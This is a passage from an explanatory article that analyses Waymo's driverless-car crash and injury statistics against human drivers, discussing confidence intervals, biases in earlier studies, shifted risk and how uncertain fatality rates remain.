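A tendency to miss pedestrians should appear in the pedestrian crash rate, but IIHS's study includes only one pedestrian crash involving a driverless Waymo, which is too few to tell. The estimated rate was 76% lower than for human drivers, with an interval from 97% lower to 69% higher. For cyclists, with three crashes, the estimated rate was 19% higher than for human drivers and just as uncertain.

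Waymo's longer record has seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. The table gives the company's figures for the main types of injury crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |
| Vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
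| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |

Seven is a small number, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. The usual way to express this is an exact Poisson interval. For k observed crashes, it runs from the expected number λ_L at which k or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time to the number λ_U at which k or fewer would:

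P(X ≥ k | λ_L) = 0.025 and P(X ≤ k | λ_U) = 0.025

For seven crashes the limits are 2.8 and 14.4. Dividing by 93 gives a reduction of between about 84% and 97%.

That interval was calculated as if the 93 were exact, but it isn't. IIHS's rate of pedestrian crashes for human drivers is a much lower benchmark, at 0.084 per million miles. It covers whole urban areas and isn't adjusted for unreported crashes or dense streets. At that rate, human drivers would have hit 23 pedestrians, and Waymo's seven would still be 69% fewer, with an interval of 37% to 88%.

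This is the best evidence so far against the claim that missed pedestrians make a driverless car more dangerous than human drivers on average. It doesn't show that Waymo's cars detect everyone or that they do well in rare scenes. In the break-even example, a car could be far worse than human drivers in such scenes and still have a better overall record. But if silent misses are common in Waymo's cars, few of those misses end in an injury.

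The smallest reduction in the table is in crashes where one vehicle runs into the back of another, probably because an automated driving system has much less control over the driver behind it than over its own driving. In IIHS's data on two-vehicle crashes of this kind, Waymo's cars struck the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles struck them from behind only 40% less often.

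### Why earlier comparisons favoured people

In the first large comparison, *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues studied reports that 12 manufacturers had filed with California for 2014 to 2016, covering 144 test cars and 1.1 million miles. They counted 42 accidents and concluded that the cars were between 15 and 4,000 times worse than human drivers in accidents per mile.

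California required companies to report even slight damage. In both accidents that Banerjee and colleagues describe in detail, another driver ran into the back of a Waymo prototype at low speed. The cars also had test drivers, and in one of the two collisions the test driver had taken over. The range is so wide partly because some fleets drove very few miles. Cruise reported 14 accidents in about 10,000 miles, while Waymo reported 25 in just over a million. An earlier IIHS study, from 2017, counted only crashes that would have been reported to the police and found that Google's cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had 64% fewer than human drivers.

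Banerjee and colleagues' other main finding has held up better. In 64% of the cases where a test driver had to take over, they attributed the takeover to the machine-learning system. This shows where the prototypes were weak, but it is little evidence of how a much later system compares with human drivers.

According to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025), Cummings compared crashes from December 2021 to November 2023 and found about 1,000 per 100 million miles for Waymo, 3,000 for Cruise and 4,000 for Zoox. The rate was 224 for human drivers in general, but nearly 1,400 for people driving for services such as Uber and Lyft. She thought Waymo was at best on par with these ride-service drivers, and therefore four to six times as dangerous as the average human driver.

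Waymo's figure of 1,000 is fairly close to the 745 per 100 million miles in IIHS's data before filtering by police reporting, so much of the gap with human drivers probably comes from minor contacts that people would not report. The units may also differ. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. A fleet's record counts crashed vehicles, so the human benchmark should too. Nationally, people have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Cummings's human figure of 2.24 per million looks more like a count of crashes, which would understate the human rate by almost half.

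She also found that nearly half the automated cars' crashes were rear-end collisions, about twice the share for human drivers, and blamed phantom braking for many of them. A safer car can still have a larger share of these collisions, as IIHS's later data show. Being hit from behind accounted for 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of human drivers' crashes, but Waymo crashed so much less overall that its rate of these crashes per mile was still 40% lower. That estimate is based on only 13 cases, and its interval narrowly includes no difference.

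Her analysis of causes is more useful than her crash rates. If she is right, about half of the crashes involved a car reacting to something that was not there, and only about 10% came from failing to detect an object. However, failing to detect a pedestrian can do far more harm than a minor rear-end collision.

Abdel-Aty and Ding's matched study of 2024 compared crashes of automated vehicles with similar crashes of human-driven ones. The automated vehicles did worse at dawn, at dusk and in turns. This fits the concern about low light, but a comparison of crashes that doesn't account for miles driven cannot show who crashes more often. Suppose people crash 3 times per million miles by day and 4 times at dusk, while an automated car crashes 0.5 times by day and 2 times at dusk. The car's rate quadruples at dusk while people's rises by a third, so dusk looks like the car's particular weakness,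 even though it still crashes half as often as people do then. IIHS could not resolve the question for Waymo because nobody has published the fleet's mileage by time of day.

### Whose miles, and on which roads

Both sets of recent figures use mileage that Waymo supplied. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, but not miles. The 68% reduction in IIHS's study would disappear only if Waymo had reported about three times the distance it really drove. A smaller exaggeration would mean that the real reduction was less than 68%. The number of crashes is harder to understate, because NHTSA can investigate missing reports, as it did with Cruise.

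The larger problem is that some companies provide no mileage. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator to volunteer it. IIHS counted 41 crashes of Cruise cars with no human driver that may have been serious enough to involve the police. Dividing them by the roughly five million miles in Cruise's own account gives about eight per million, twice the average human rate in the study. This is only a rough guess because the mileage is vague, but it is a good reason not to apply Waymo's record to other fleets.

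The crash record of driverless fleets does not apply to driver-assistance systems, which carry different risks (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites an analysis in which early users of one such feature had an estimated crash rate 11% higher with it on than with it off.

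In some respects, Waymo's operating domain also favors it in the comparison. None of its cities has much snow. In IIHS's study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None happened on roads with a limit above 45 mph, where people had about a fifth of theirs. Crashes on slower roads are less severe, so some of the reduction in injuries may come from where the cars drive. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of people's, so its cars may do more of their driving at night, when human crash rates are higher. Researchers cannot adjust for speed limits or darkness without mileage for each condition.

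Another bias is that about half of the Waymo cars in IIHS's 64 crashes had nobody on board, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is fairly convincing, since empty cars cannot explain a drop in hard impacts.

Police records also undercount human crashes because about half go unreported. Unless researchers correct for this, human drivers look safer than they are, so the undercount casts more doubt on the older comparisons than on Waymo's advantage.

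In a headline, Streetsblog USA called the standard set by the average driver "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a fleet safe. Nobody can yet calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers to use instead, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. By Waymo's own figures, if such drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower than theirs. They would match Waymo only if their rate was less than a fifth of the average.

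### Lower total risk can hide shifted risk

Koopman and Widen accept that an automated vehicle should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but argue that this is not enough. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but where every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but all the remaining deaths are caused by automated vehicles rolling through stop signs. Even though more people survive in both cases, many people would reject the first outcome because the harm falls on one vulnerable group, and the second because the harm comes from breaking a basic traffic rule.

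In Waymo's figures, injury crashes fell for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as well as for people in cars, so the fleet as a whole has not made passengers safer by putting people outside the car at greater risk. But these groups are broad, and Koopman and Widen are also concerned about road workers, children, disabled people and people with darker skin, whom injury records seldom count separately.

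Even if they did, seven pedestrian crashes are too few to split by type of pedestrian. Suppose road workers on foot account for 3 of the 93 pedestrian injuries expected from human drivers. If six of Waymo's seven crashes had injured road workers, their risk would have been double that with human drivers, even though total pedestrian injuries were still 93% lower. Researchers could not be confident that the doubling was real, because when three injuries are expected, six or more occur by chance about 8% of the time.

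Koopman (2024) reports that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents that the San Francisco fire department recorded were in the Tenderloin, an economically distressed district. These are incidents rather than injuries, and the 15% share is hard to interpret without knowing how much robotaxis drove there or how often the fire department went there. A better record would need to include incidents such as a delayed fire engine, which a citywide injury rate does not count.

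Koopman and Widen also warn of what they call a risk subsidy. A new car may have good automatic emergency braking and other safety features that the average car lacks. If those features prevent many crashes and the automated driving system causes a few, the car can still crash less often than the average human-driven car, although a person driving the same car would do better. Insurance data suggest that these features explain little of Waymo's advantage. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering about 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021.

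### How many deaths to expect

Crash counts say least about the worst outcome. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, that would be

2.713 × 1.02 ≈ 2.8 deaths

A fleet with the same death rate as the average driver would therefore have about a 6% chance of driving this far without a death. Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the usual 95% confidence standard for showing that the fleet was safer.

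Waymo's vehicles have been involved in serious crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, an SUV hit stopped traffic at high speed, causing a pile-up that included an empty Waymo (Understanding AI, *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*). In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo and was then hit by a second vehicle (Boing Boing, *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona*, 2025). Neither case looks like a failure of the automated driving system. But the human benchmark also includes crashes in which the driver was blameless, so a fair comparison has to count such crashes for Waymo too.

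The comparison also has to count vehicles involved in fatal crashes instead of deaths. In IIHS's data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. If Waymo's total is two, its rate is about a third of the human rate, but the exact Poisson interval runs from 96% below the human rate to 21% above it. Waymo's record on serious injuries makes a lower rate of fatal crashes likely, but nobody can yet say with confidence that its rate is lower.

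Showing that a driverless fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers would take far more driving. If a fleet's true death rate were half the national average, it would have to drive roughly two billion miles to have about a four-in-five chance of demonstrating an improvement at the 95% confidence level. Over that distance, average drivers would cause 20 deaths and the fleet 10. At its average pace between the end of 2024 and June 2026, Waymo would need about another 11 years, or less if its fleet keeps growing. Koopman and Widen, writing when robotaxi companies had claimed one to three million miles each, thought a meaningful picture of deaths might need a hundred times as many. Waymo has now driven about that much, but its death rate is still uncertain.

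This uncertainty about the safety record is epistemic, and it could remain even if every car were completely certain about everything in front of it. The fleet has some true fatal-crash rate, just as each sensor in BMW's example had a true miss rate, and more driving would allow a more precise estimate of it. If engineers knew that rate exactly, the number of deaths in the next 100 million miles would still depend partly on chance, which is aleatoric uncertainty.

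More miles will not reduce this uncertainty as steadily as the formula implies. Waymo's record combines many software releases, and a new one may behave differently, as the school-bus fault showed. The Poisson calculation also assumes that crashes are independent, but Koopman and Widen warn that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it. A fleet with a 10% chance each year of a defect that kills ten people would average one death a year, but it would have a 59% chance of going five years without any.

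Bayesian methods can combine a short record with other evidence, such as simulations and the injury figures, by updating an assessor's starting belief. Suppose an assessor considers only two possibilities, that Waymo's fatal-crash rate equals the human rate or that it is a fifth of the human rate. Two fatal crashes in 271 million miles are about five times as likely in the second case. An assessor who began undecided would then be 83% confident in the lower rate, while one who began with 10% confidence in it would be only 35% confident. With so few deaths, the answer still depends heavily on the starting belief.

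Conservative Bayesian inference reduces that dependence. The assessor states only what they can justify in advance, for example 90% confidence that the software met its engineering target. They then consider every starting belief consistent with that statement and report the lowest final confidence that any of them produces. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply the method to a monitor that can override a car's planned move. In one example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed ones. If the log records only "four failures", the assessor cannot tell how many were missed interventions. Salako and Muhammad found that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use it cautiously.

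Many of the written accounts in the public crash data that IIHS used lacked detail, and companies had redacted some of them completely. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to restrict those redactions, record whether the car or a remote operator was in control just before impact, and require every company to report its mileage by month and location. These changes would let outsiders calculate crash rates for fleets other than Waymo's and notice sooner if one of them was getting worse, though fatal crashes would still be too rare to measure quickly.
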